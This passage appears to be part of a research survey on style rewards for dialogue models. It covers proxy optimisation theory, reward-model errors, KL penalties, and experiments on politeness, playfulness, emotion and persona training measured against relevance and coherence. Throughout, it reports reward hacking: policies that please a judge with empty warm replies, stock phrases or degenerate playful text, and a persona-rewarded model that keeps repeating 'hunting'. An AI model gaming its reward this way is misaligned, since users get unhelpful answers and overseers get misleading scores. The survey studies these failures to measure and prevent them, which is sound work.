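So far, we have assumed that the cheerfulness scores in the refund example are correct. Suppose instead that the scorer gives the gleeful reply 1.0, but people would give it 0.7 because it grates. This error of 0.3 multiplies the odds of that reply relative to any correctly scored reply by $e^{0.3/\beta}$, which is 1.8 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 403 at $\beta = 0.05$.

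Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat the general case by comparing the best policy for a true reward with the best policy for a flawed one. They find that the loss in true reward depends on $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$, and offer this as an explanation of why quality falls when training optimizes heavily against an imperfect reward model. A lighter penalty (a smaller $\beta$) magnifies the errors but does not always increase the loss. If the flawed score and the true reward agree on the single best reply, both policies converge on that reply as $\beta$ approaches zero, and the loss shrinks to zero.

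### Style and relevance on one budget

The covariance argument depends on what the reference model's replies are like. Another argument, from economics, does not, but it assumes that the things people want compete for something scarce. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) credits Holmström and Milgrom (1991) with the founding result that people with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure. For example, a helpline worker whose pay depends on the number of calls will tend to keep them short.

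In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) built a model of this kind for AI systems. A state of the world has $L$ attributes, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. A state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost $C$ also rises with each attribute, so raising any attribute uses up part of a shared budget. Each attribute $s_i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. A machine maximises a proxy utility that rises with some attributes and ignores at least one.

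Their Theorem 1 states that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy covers style but not relevance, and the machine has settled with relevance still above its floor. Lowering relevance slightly would free some of the budget, which the machine could use to increase style a little. That would raise the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the machine had settled.

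For example, let $s$ be style and $r$ relevance (not reward), each at least 0, and suppose the best attainable combinations lie on the curve $s^2 + r^2 = 1$. If people value the two equally, quality is $s + r$. A plain, accurate model with $s = 0.2$ and $r = 0.98$ has a quality of 1.18. As style rises along the curve, quality climbs to 1.41, where $s$ and $r$ are both 0.71, and then falls to 1.00 at $s = 1$, where relevance is 0.

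The loss comes late because each further gain in style lowers relevance by more than the last. Near the start, a small gain in style lowers relevance by about a fifth as much, but at $s = 0.9$ it lowers relevance by twice as much. With equal weights, the total stays above its starting value until $s$ reaches 0.98, so on this curve only extreme training does net harm. If relevance counts double, the total peaks at $s = 0.45$ and drops below its starting value at $s = 0.66$. The same training run can therefore be an improvement for a storytelling companion but a failure for a refund desk, where relevance matters more.

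Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small increases in a proxy can raise true utility. This holds if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, where sensitivity is the utility an attribute adds per unit of budget, and if the machine is efficient, meaning that it gives up relevance only to gain style. At the start of the curve, style adds about 2.5 and relevance about 0.5, so a plain model has the most to gain from a little style training. The efficiency condition is demanding, however, because a style score doesn't stop a policy from losing relevance without gaining any style.

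### How bad the end point must be

Theorem 1 leaves open whether the final state is worse than the starting one. To settle this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition. For a given level of utility $u$, the set of states that satisfy the budget and are worth at least $u$, ignoring the floors, must be compact (closed and bounded). This means that moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that either breaks the budget or is worth less than $u$. Theorem 2 states that the condition holds for every $u$ if and only if a low enough floor on an omitted attribute can always make optimisation end at or below any chosen level of utility. The result covers every proxy that rises continuously with its own attributes and omits at least one attribute.

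The philosopher Neth raises two objections in *Against Proxy Optimization*, one of which is that the floors may not be low enough. In Neth's example, true utility is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$, the budget is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and both floors are 0. Maximising $x$ gives a true utility of about 4.25, which is a loss from a starting point of (3, 3), where it is 6, but a gain from (2, 2), where it is 4.

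The other objection is that the compactness condition rules out any utility with a lower limit, although proxies can fail in those cases too. This matters for dialogue because the usual rating scales have a minimum, such as 1 on a 1-to-5 scale for relevance. If quality means such a rating, Theorem 2 does not apply, but Theorem 1 still does.

Neth prefers to assume that the best possible states do not have every omitted feature at its minimum, which few people would dispute for relevance. Together with Theorem 1, this assumption implies that a policy that settles at maximum style is not the best one available, although it may still be better than the reference model. There are exceptions. In another of Neth's examples, the measured feature is always worth more than the other feature it displaces, and maximising the proxy also maximises true utility.

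### Whether replies have a budget

The model's central assumption holds in some cases. If a reply is limited to 50 tokens, using some for good wishes leaves fewer for refund instructions. A network's finite capacity may have a similar effect, since the same parameters produce both style and content.

But a budget forces a trade-off only when the model is already using all of it. Suppose the model starts at $s = 0.2$ and $r = 0.6$, inside the curve. It can move to $s = 0.6$ and $r = 0.8$, improving both style and relevance, or raise style to 0.8 with no loss of relevance. More style requires less relevance only beyond that point. Similarly, when a reply is well short of its length limit, the policy can add style without deleting the useful sentence.

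Economists distinguish between substitute and complementary tasks. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that effort on one task makes additional effort on a substitute harder and additional effort on a complement easier. Dialogue involves both kinds of task. Pleasantries and instructions are substitutes under a tight length limit, but working out why a customer is upset can make a reply both kinder and more relevant.

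Scarcity isn't necessary for a loss of relevance either. The refund example has no length limit, and the gleeful reply could have included the instructions without being any less cheerful. Relevance fell because the reference model's most cheerful replies happened to have no useful content, and the score did not penalise this. A budget limits which combinations of cheer and relevance are possible, but the covariance between the two determines which of them training moves towards, so a policy can lose relevance long before a budget forces it to.

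Experiments by Lu and Jiang also suggest that the properties do not inherently conflict. They trained small models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and tried nine established methods of combining the three. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the methods improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, and the model failed to learn with the ninth. On Qwen3-1.7B, seven of the nine improved all three properties. Accuracy fell again on every model tested with 7 or 8 billion parameters, except the one from the Qwen3 family.

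These runs included accuracy in the reward, so they do not test training on style alone, and they used mathematics rather than conversation. Still, they show that the same rewards can trade off against each other in one model and improve together in another. Lu and Jiang's theory suggests one reason is that training can stall on the objectives that are easiest to improve when the starting model gives little probability to the best overall answer.

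### Ties and wrong weights

Some losses of relevance bring no gain in the score being trained. A judge that rates warmth from 1 to 5 will give its top score to many replies, only some of which answer the question. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses such ties by writing the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part. Suppose a policy is optimal for the training reward, but at some point it reaches, one of the choices that are also optimal for that reward would earn more of the missing part than the policy's usual behaviour does. The policy then does strictly worse on the true reward than it could. Xu calls such a policy a "clever slacker". In the warmth case, it would give up relevance that it could have had without lowering its warmth score.

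Xu also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can break a tie, so behaviour may change abruptly. A tiny bonus for relevance could then move a policy from the empty warm replies to the useful ones. With a KL penalty the change is more gradual. A bonus of 0.05 multiplies the odds in favour of the useful reply by 1.1 at $\beta = 0.5$, by 2.7 at $\beta = 0.05$ and by 148 at $\beta = 0.01$. Without any bonus, replies with equal scores keep the odds they had under the reference model, so the penalty favours relevant replies only as much as the reference model did.

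Including relevance in the reward is not enough if its weight is wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at different rates than people do. The frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible states are bounded, maximizing some such proxy brings true value to a given level or below if and only if at least one state on the frontier has a true value that low. Every point on the style and relevance curve is on the frontier, including the end where relevance is zero. A reward of $10s + r$ includes relevance, but its maximum is at $s = 0.995$ and $r = 0.10$.

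The theorem proves that a damaging proxy exists, but it doesn't show that designers are likely to choose it. With style and relevance as the only attributes, designers can at least try several weights and compare the results.

### Scoring errors that do no harm, and some that help

Cross and colleagues also prove that, in a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong value can lead a sufficiently powerful optimiser to the worst state. This happens if the worst state wrongly receives the top value. One of the optimisers they consider uses the same exponential weighting as $\pi_\beta$, with optimising power in place of $1/\beta$.

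The result concerns what happens when optimisation continues without limit. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the course of training. It proves that if two rewards differ only on outputs that the starting policy hardly ever produces, training on either gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. The required rarity of those outputs grows exponentially with training time.

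The refund example shows how both results can hold. If the gleeful reply had scored 0 for cheerfulness instead of 1, the best policy would have been almost the same at $\beta = 0.5$ but very different at $\beta = 0.05$. Testers who sample a few hundred replies from the reference model may never see the reply that later dominates. Whether missing it matters depends on how far they intend to train.

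Shang and colleagues identify another harmless kind of error. An output whose proxy reward is below the policy's initial average generally loses probability, so it makes little difference how far below it is. In the refund example, mean cheerfulness starts at 0.364, so whether the scorer gives the curt reply 0.1 or 0.3 hardly affects the result of training. Errors are more dangerous when they involve outputs with above-average scores.

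Ordinary policy gradient training also follows a different path from the exponential formula. In the simplest version of their model, a reply's logit (its log-probability before normalisation) grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. At the start of the refund example, that rate is 0.38 × 0.236, or about 0.09, for the friendly reply and 0.001 × 0.636, or about 0.0006, for the gleeful one. Training therefore raises the friendly reply's logit about 140 times faster. It may keep favouring that reply for some time even though the gleeful one has the highest score, which would happen to benefit relevance. In a real network, replies share features, so learning to open with "Happy to help!" could also make gleeful openings more likely.

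The same tendency can keep a model from producing a reply that its designers want. Shang and colleagues prove this for a policy that often produces a mediocre output and rarely the best one. Training on the true reward can concentrate the policy on the mediocre output and stall it there for an arbitrarily long time, if the best output is rare enough at the start. A flawed reward that gives the mediocre output a low score avoids the delay. In a small simulation, the best output earned 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy stalled at the mediocre output. When the researchers lowered the mediocre reward to −1, the policy moved directly towards the best output.

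The consoling reply to the baker with the burnt loaf could be such a mediocre output, since it is warm but does not mention the oven. If the model often consoles and seldom offers both comfort and a diagnosis, a judge that scored the consoling reply too low for warmth might lead the model sooner to the useful reply that offers both, even though it would measure warmth less accurately.

Shang and colleagues found similar evidence when they used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added instructions, such as a requirement to begin the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction the reply followed, and the other gave one point only if the reply followed both. When the model could already follow one instruction much more often than the other, the half-point reward sometimes taught it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught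 it both. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, the half-point reward taught both instructions quickly despite a large initial gap. A reward that adds style and relevance scores together could similarly teach mostly style if style is easier for the model to improve.

The dependence on the policy is another reason not to choose a reward model by its test accuracy alone. The researchers trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and used another reward model as a stand-in for the truth. They then adjusted the usual accuracy measure to exclude errors that are harmless under their theory. The adjusted measure was usually better at predicting which reward models would produce good policies, but its correlation with the actual gains stayed below 0.4.

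## Measuring style gains against relevance and coherence

The reward can rise when a model gains the trait but loses relevance, when it hacks the reward without gaining the trait, or when both the trait and relevance improve. Researchers therefore have to measure the trait and relevance separately from the reward.

### What a sound test needs

The trait needs a measure that was not used in training, such as human ratings or a different judge with a different rubric. A policy that learned to add exclamation marks because one judge rewarded them will still score highly with that judge after training. Relevance or coherence (whether the text makes sense as a whole) needs a separate score. If a language model does the judging, using a separate call for each score makes it less likely that a reply's charm will also raise its score for relevance or coherence.

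Testers also need to compare models trained at several strengths. In the refund example, relevance rose under light training and fell under heavy training, so testing at only one strength would have been misleading. A model trained with the reward reversed helps separate the effect of the style from the effect of extra training. This control appears later in the experiments on warmth.

A test of two methods should compare them at equal trait strength or equal KL divergence. For example, if two methods make a chatbot more cheerful and human raters score cheerfulness and relevance from 0 to 100, the test could compare the methods' relevance scores at the same cheerfulness score.

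| Training strength | A: cheerfulness | A: relevance | B: cheerfulness | B: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50 | 84 | 45 | 88 |
| Medium | 70 | 66 | 60 | 84 |
| Heavy | 90 | 30 | 75 | 76 |

On cheerfulness alone, method A scores higher than method B, 90 to 75. But at a cheerfulness of 70, A's relevance is 66 and B's is about 79, by interpolation. If the designers require a relevance of at least 75, A can reach a cheerfulness of only 60, while B can reach at least 75.

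Matching methods on KL divergence instead measures how much cheerfulness each one gains for a given distance from the reference model. This helps identify methods that change the model more than necessary, as GRPO did in the tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. Matching on cheerfulness itself is more direct for a designer who wants a certain level of it.

Much of the work comparing style gains with coherence concerns activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it writes but not its weights, so researchers can vary the strength without retraining. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) adjusted each method's strength until its replies scored 80 out of 100 for coherence, then compared trait scores. On Qwen2.5-7B, a vector computed as a difference between average activations scored 74.8, and a vector trained to make trait-expressing replies more likely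 scored 69.5. When they instead matched the coherence of replies from a model simply prompted to show the trait, evidently a stricter level, the order reversed, with scores of 34.8 and 51.8. Even a comparison at matched coherence can therefore mislead if it uses only one level, so it is safer to report trait scores across a range of levels.

A combined score can still rise when relevance falls. AxBench, a steering benchmark that Heyman and Vandeputte also used, takes the harmonic mean of three scores from 0 to 2, for expression of the target concept, fluency and relevance. The harmonic mean is zero if any score is zero, but otherwise a gain in one score can outweigh a loss in another. If fluency is 1.5, raising expression from 0.5 to 1 while relevance drops from 1.5 to 1 lifts the mean from 0.90 to 1.13. Something similar happened on Gemma-2-2B, where Heyman and Vandeputte's best method scored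 0.871 and prompting scored 0.731. The gain came from stronger expression of the concept, while relevance dropped noticeably.

### Playfulness at increasing strengths

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) raised single style traits in Llama-3.1-8B and scored trait expression and coherence separately at each strength. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) rather than online reinforcement learning. DPO learns from pairs of replies collected in advance, one chosen and one rejected. The policy never writes replies for a scorer to grade during training, so it can't earn reward for a strange new reply it happens to find. The experiment therefore shows what happens as designers put more weight on a style, but not how readily a policy finds exploits of its own.

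The training data were about 260,000 general-purpose preference pairs. To add playfulness, the researchers took the model's average activations over replies written under instructions to be playful, and subtracted the average over replies written under opposite instructions. The result is a direction in the model's activation space. The playfulness reading $a(x,y)$ is the highest value along this direction at any token of the reply. In the form that amplifies a trait, the loss on one pair is

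$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta - \lambda\,[a(x,y_+) - a(x,y_-)]\big).$$

Here $y_+$ is the chosen reply and $y_-$ the rejected one. $\Delta_\theta$ is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of $y_+$ than that of $y_-$, relative to the reference model. If the chosen reply is the more playful of the two, $\Delta_\theta$ has to be larger before the loss becomes small, and increasing $\lambda$ raises the required value further. In the ideal case, the trained policy follows the exponential formula given earlier with $\lambda a$ added to the reward, so the covariance argument also applies.

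The researchers tested playfulness on 100 single-turn prompts, such as "I just spilled coffee on my keyboard." For each prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 judged five replies from the baseline and five from the trained model. It rated playfulness from 0 ("none") to 4 ("dramatic") and gave a separate yes or no for coherence. The playfulness ratings were independent of the training signal because that signal came from the model's own activations. The third measure was a set of 17 reasoning tasks, on which the model averaged 43.1% without added playfulness.

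| Weight on playfulness, $\lambda$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in task average (percentage points) | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −3.3 | −6.9 | −10.7 |

Trait expression rose with every increase in $\lambda$. Accuracy on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, fell from a baseline of 25.5% to 0.3% at $\lambda = 32$. Bhalla and colleagues warn that such over-trained models can still rate high on the trait, because the playful manner persists even when the output is degenerate. They conclude that trait expression is misleading on its own and should be measured alongside coherence.

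Their rubric partly explains the high ratings. The judge rates how densely playful markers fill the reply, however broken the reply is. This rightly keeps the two measures separate, but it also means that the trait score doesn't show when replies collapse. In other set-ups the trait score does eventually fall. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found that trait expression typically peaked at low to moderate steering strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout.

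Bhalla and colleagues also trained for a poetic style, but applied the extra term only to the roughly 6,400 pairs whose chosen reply was creative writing. The task average stayed within a point of the baseline at every $\lambda$ up to 64, and one of the models gained 40 Elo points on a creative-writing benchmark that ranks models by pairwise comparisons. The researchers attribute the small losses to this restriction, which probably helped. But they compared the poetic and playful models at equal $\lambda$, not at equal trait strength. The poetic term applied to only about 2.5% of the pairs, so the same $\lambda$ changed the model much less overall, and the two traits may also differ in how much they disrupt reasoning.

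Reasoning tasks cannot replace a measure of conversation. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models towards six personas, including humorous and passionate ones. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by at most 0.5% for every persona except one that fabricates information, even at steering strengths that made the replies incoherent. Scores on an instruction-following test declined only modestly, and later than coherence did. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which may be why a model that can no longer write a sensible paragraph still gets it right.

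### Trait strength at a fixed level of coherence

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, measured how strongly several steering methods could express a trait while mean coherence stayed at or above 75 out of 100. They did not fine-tune the language models. Their own method, PersonaDose, trains a small separate network that takes a description of the trait and shifts the model's activations as it writes. A longer shift generally gives a stronger trait. The main alternative, contrastive activation addition (CAA), adds a fixed vector, computed like the playfulness direction above. RepE and the linear separator also add fixed vectors but compute them differently. The generic flow uses a network like PersonaDose's that was not trained on personas.

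GPT-4.1-mini scored trait and coherence separately. The researchers tried 13 strengths per method, with ten replies to each of 20 questions. They kept the highest trait score among the strengths that met the coherence limit. The table gives averages over three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating).

| Model | PersonaDose | CAA | Linear separator | RepE | Generic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
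| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1 | 41.9 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.3 | 64.0 | 58.6 | 31.4 | 46.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 86.0 | 68.2 | 50.2 | 40.3 | 42.7 |

The averages hide large differences between traits. On Qwen, PersonaDose's higher average comes entirely from the evil persona, where it scored 71.5 and CAA scored 3.3. CAA scored higher on the other two traits. Results were mixed for traits that designers are more likely to want. For humour, PersonaDose led by 76.6 to 34.9 on Llama, but CAA led by 69.8 to 62.2 on Qwen. CAA also led for optimism on Qwen and Gemma.

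A strength that meets the coherence limit on one set of questions may fail on another. When Jin and colleagues chose PersonaDose's strengths on ten questions and tested them on ten others, the trait scores held up, but mean coherence stayed at 75 or above for only one of the three traits on Llama, two on Qwen and all three on Gemma. Picking the strongest setting that passes naturally leads to such failures, since that setting is often close to the limit and may have passed partly by luck. Replies can also average 75 when one in four is gibberish, if the other three score 100.

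The researchers also compared methods at equal trait strength. They measured how the trait score rose with steering strength, then used that curve to choose the steering strength for target scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80. For targets within its range, PersonaDose missed by about five or six points on average. On the 17 combinations of trait and target that it shared with CAA on Llama, three further judges from different companies each rated PersonaDose's replies as more coherent, by 11.7 to 16.1 points. The judges found no clear difference in how closely the two methods hit their targets, so weaker trait expression probably doesn't explain the difference in coherence. This comparison is better evidence for PersonaDose than its higher maximum scores, though it covers only one model.

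### What coherence scores leave out

Researchers use "coherence" to mean different things. *Persona Dosing* uses it to mean that a reply is intelligible, and explicitly excludes factual correctness. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) also tells its judge that a completely incorrect answer could still score 100. *ORBIT* (2026), which presents another steering method, counts responsiveness to the question as part of coherence but tells the judge to ignore factual errors. Bhalla and colleagues call a reply incoherent only if it is degenerate, severely off-topic or without any usable answer.

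The customer with the broken lamp got the gleeful reply, "Yay! What a gorgeous day to be shopping for lamps!" It is intelligible, so it could score well on intelligibility. It should score lower on the *ORBIT* rubric and fail the yes-or-no rubric. But a yes-or-no rubric can't measure a partial loss. A reply that explains how to request the refund but no longer mentions when the money will arrive would pass as easily as the full one.

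The safest course is to score relevance separately, as Bas and Novak did. Steered replies averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for replies from two models that were prompted to show the behaviour. Yet steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model on personality traits, 90.8 to 87.9. The relevance averages cover all 50 behaviours, so they don't show how much relevance fell for personality traits, but the trait scores alone would not have revealed the low relevance.

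### How far to trust the judges

Most of these results depend on a single judge model. Bas and Novak point out that such a judge may rate a trait by how easy it is to detect rather than how well the dialogue model expresses it, and so favour caricature. The same bias would make over-training look successful.

Checks with more than one judge model give some reassurance about the scores. For *ORBIT*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored replies first scored by GPT-4o-mini, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.775 for traits and 0.860 for coherence. Both sets ranked the methods in the same order when steering combined two or three traits. When steering targeted one trait, the top methods had close scores and the rankings differed on the top two. In *PERSONA* (2026), trait expression rose with steering strength according to judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Large differences therefore seem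 to hold when the judge changes, but small ones may not. Agreement between language models still can't rule out a shared bias toward exaggerated traits.

Human ratings can test for that, but people may agree only moderately about a trait such as politeness, which raters also scored in some of the early experiments described later. Suppose any two raters' scores correlate at 0.5 and their disagreements are random noise. The average of $k$ raters then has a reliability of

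$$R_k = \frac{0.5k}{1 + 0.5(k-1)},$$

and even a perfect judge could correlate with that average at no more than $\sqrt{R_k}$. The ceiling is 0.71 with one rater, 0.87 with three and 0.95 with ten. A judge that correlates at 0.7 with a single person may thus be about as good as the test can show, while the same figure against ten people would reveal a real weakness. If the raters disagree because their tastes differ, averaging hides something that designers need to know, since a level of warmth that suits the average rater may suit few actual users.

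## Early experiments with politeness, emotion and persona rewards

Between 2017 and 2020, several research groups trained dialogue models on rewards for politeness, emotion or fit with a persona. Most were small recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. They learned to converse from scratch on film scripts, subtitles, tweets or crowdsourced chat. Their replies were often vague even before reinforcement learning, so their absolute ratings are a poor guide to current systems. The experiments are still useful because several strengthened a style without a measured loss of quality, and others removed a safeguard to test its effect.

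### A politeness reward without a measured loss

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, first trained a politeness classifier, a recurrent network followed by a layer that picks out short phrases. They trained it on requests from Wikipedia and the question site Stack Exchange that people had labelled polite or rude. A version trained only on the Wikipedia requests correctly classified 85.0% of new Wikipedia requests and 70.2% of Stack Exchange requests. Film dialogue was even less like the training data, and the classifier gave the line "they were in a car accident" a politeness score of only 0.10.

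The dialogue model learned from 245,000 short exchanges in film scripts. For the version called Polite-RL, the researchers trained it on the loss

$$L = L_{\text{ML}} + \beta L_{\text{RL}}, \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -(R - 0.5)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x).$$

$L_{\text{ML}}$ is the likelihood loss, the negative log-probability of the reply in the script. $R$ is the classifier's probability that a reply $y_s$ sampled from the policy is polite. Here $\beta$, which Niu and Bansal set to 2.0, weights the style reward, so raising it pushes the policy harder towards politeness. In a KL penalty, a higher $\beta$ instead keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

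The classifier's input was only the reply, so only $L_{\text{ML}}$ could encourage the model to stay relevant. Two crowdworkers rated each model's replies to 300 film contexts from 1 to 5 for politeness and for quality, which covered relevance and coherence.

| Model | Politeness (people) | Quality (people) | Politeness (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.11 | 3.42 | 0.49 |
| Polite-RL | 3.50 | 3.54 | 0.61 |
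| Fusion | 3.23 | 3.05 | 0.61 |
| Label fine-tuning | 3.63 | 3.39 | 0.72 |
| Ten stock phrases | 3.66 | 2.99 | 0.93 |

Polite-RL's gain in politeness was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but its gain in quality was not. The raters agreed only modestly about quality (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the test could have missed a small loss.

The Fusion model averaged the base model's next-word probabilities with those of a language model trained only on polite lines. This second model did not take the conversation as input, and response quality fell significantly. Fusion and Polite-RL had the same average politeness classifier score, so they can be compared at roughly equal reward. People preferred Polite-RL for both politeness and quality.

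Label fine-tuning used no reward. It attached a politeness score to each real reply during training and set the score high at test time. Its politeness did not differ significantly from Polite-RL's, so reaching that level did not require reinforcement learning.

The stock-phrase system chose among ten lines such as "no problem." and "you're welcome." It scored far higher than label fine-tuning on the classifier, yet people found it hardly any more polite. A policy trained only to raise the classifier score could have much the same result.

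In a footnote, Niu and Bansal report replacing Polite-RL's constant baseline of 0.5 with a self-critical baseline, the score of the reply the model produces when it always picks its most probable next word. Training then usually converged on a few generic, very polite replies. They suspect this happened because a sampled reply received a positive reward only if it was more polite than the model's default reply, so training always pushed the policy to become more polite.

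That explanation seems incomplete, because neither baseline changes the expected gradient. However, the self-critical baseline probably reduced gradient noise, which may have let the policy raise its politeness score further. If so, the constant baseline preserved quality partly by making training less effective. Consistent with this, Polite-RL's average classifier score rose only from 0.49 to 0.61.

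Even with this light training, some of Polite-RL's compliments were misdirected. After a line about a man whose lips twisted into a smile, it replied to the other speaker, "your lips are so beautiful." The classifier could not detect that the compliment was addressed to the wrong person.

### How a likelihood term restrains the policy

A short calculation shows what mixing likelihood with reward can prevent. Suppose that every reply in the training data gets the same style score, and that a stock reply which nobody in the data uses scores higher by $\Delta$. Let the policy give the stock reply a share $s$ of its probability and shrink all real replies in proportion. The likelihood loss then rises by $-\log(1-s)$, while the expected reward rises by $s\Delta$. Writing $w$ for the style weight, to keep it apart from the KL penalty's $\beta$, the total loss changes by

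$$-\log(1-s) - w s \Delta.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share for the policy:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{w\Delta} \quad \text{if } w\Delta > 1, \qquad \text{and } s = 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

The stock reply does not appear until $w\Delta$ reaches 1, and then its share of replies grows quickly. In the politeness experiment, the base model's replies averaged 0.49 and a perfectly polite phrase could score close to 1, so $\Delta$ was about 0.5. At the chosen weight of 2, the product is about 1. At a weight of 4, half of the policy's replies would be the stock one. The calculation is rough because real replies vary in politeness, and a policy can first favour the politer ones, which raises the threshold. Still, it shows how a modest increase in the weight could make a harmless reward damaging.

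A KL penalty penalizes a stock reply more the more rarely the reference model gives it, whereas rarity makes no difference to the threshold above. But the KL penalty for abandoning real replies is finite, while the likelihood loss grows without limit. Switching completely to a reply that the reference model gives once in a million times incurs a penalty of $\beta \log 10^6$, or about 0.55 at $\beta = 0.04$, which a reward gain of 0.6 would outweigh.

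### Emoji as labels for emotion

Zhou and Wang (2017) used a similar mixture to control emotion in *MOJITALK*. They collected about 597,000 pairs of tweets and replies for training and used the emoji in each reply, one of 64, as its emotion label. Their main model, a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), combines the tweet and the requested emoji with a random vector so it can give varied replies to the same tweet. The reward for each generated reply was the probability that a separate classifier assigned to the requested emoji.

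The researchers warned that this reward had nothing to do with the task of replying and could quickly reduce the model to generic responses. They added two safeguards:

- If the classifier already ranked the requested emoji first, the reward had no effect on that reply. If the emoji ranked second to fifth, the update had half its usual size.
- The full loss was $\mathcal{L}' - \lambda \mathcal{J}'$, where $\mathcal{L}'$ trains the model to reproduce real replies, $\mathcal{J}'$ is the reward term and $\lambda = 1$. The reward term entered only after two passes through the data.

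Unlike most attribute scores, the ranking rule sets a point at which a reply has enough emotion.

On the test set, the classifier ranked the requested emoji among its top five for 77.3% of replies, up from 75.1%. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to real replies, rose from 36.9 to 38.3. Replies also became less varied, as the share of three-word sequences that were distinct fell from 36.5% to 33.7%.

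The emotion gain is weak evidence because the same classifier supplied the reward and the test score. At test time, the researchers also sampled five replies from each CVAE and kept the one the classifier scored highest. The classifier put the right emoji in its top five for only 57.8% of human replies, and it rated both models' replies as more typical of their emoji than the human ones.

Human judgments are more informative. For each of 100 items, five judges compared each CVAE's reply with a simpler model's. Replies from the CVAE trained with the reward fitted the emoji better than the simpler model's in 50.0% of judgments and worse in 19.6%, compared with 48.4% and 26.2% for the CVAE trained without it. Both CVAEs answered the tweet about as well as the simpler model. The judges never compared the two CVAEs with each other, so they could have missed a small difference in relevance. Zhou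 and Wang also noticed that the reward sometimes produced long replies of several stacked sentences, a problem they expected to get worse with a larger $\lambda$.

### Rewarding persona consistency alone

Persona experiments are clearer tests of what happens without a safeguard. A persona in these experiments is a few short facts, such as "i like hunting." The usual scorer is a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It compares the reply with each fact without using the user's message.

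Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, combined two rewards for a small recurrent model:

$$R = 0.4\,R_{\text{natural}} + 0.6\,R_{\text{consistent}}.$$

$R_{\text{consistent}}$ is the highest probability that the reply follows from any persona fact minus the highest probability that it contradicts one. $R_{\text{natural}}$ is another classifier's probability that a person wrote the reply. The researchers kept retraining this second classifier on the policy's latest replies. They also added likelihood training on real replies, because training on the rewards alone was unstable.

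The table gives results for each combination of rewards. Relevance is how close a reply's word meanings are to those of the real reply, and variety is the share of distinct two-word sequences. Consistency was measured with a different inference model from the one used in training.

| Reward | Perplexity | Relevance | Variety | Follows from persona | Contradicts persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
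| None | 34.5 | 63.8 | 8.2% | 13.2% | 12.1% |
| Consistency | 41.3 | 59.9 | 5.2% | 17.1% | 7.2% |
| Naturalness | 32.3 | 64.8 | 10.8% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Both | 29.9 | 66.9 | 12.8% | 19.1% | 5.6% |

With consistency as the only reward, the model followed its persona more often but did worse on the three other measures. The consistency gain also appeared when a separate model scored consistency, so this looks more like a trade-off than simple exploitation of the scorer. Likelihood training apparently continued during this test, so it was not enough by itself to prevent the declines.

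Adding the naturalness reward reversed the losses and raised consistency further. Relevance did not fall, even though the naturalness classifier also read only the reply. A judge with the same limitation led to fluent non-sequiturs in *Echo-N1*. The likelihood training may explain the difference, but the relevance measure is also crude. People rated only the complete systems, and they gave the model trained with the combined reward 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.12 for the best competing model.

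A pretrained model could fail much more dramatically. Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, started from GPT, an early pretrained language model, after ordinary fine-tuning on persona conversations. Their reinforcement learning had no likelihood term or KL penalty, so everything depended on the reward:

$$R = 0.40\,R_1 + 0.16\,R_2 + 0.22\,R_3 + 0.22\,R_4.$$

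$R_1$ measures persona consistency and counts contradictions double. $R_2$ measures the reply's similarity to the user's last message, $R_3$ measures fluency using a separate language model, and $R_4$ falls when the reply repeats words. The researchers chose the weights that produced replies with the most words in common with the real replies in held-out conversations.

When trained on $R_1$ alone, a policy with a hunting persona answered both a greeting and a question about hobbies by repeating "hunting". Another policy trained this way, with an aircraft mechanic persona, answered the hobby question sensibly at first but then kept adding that it fixed planes.

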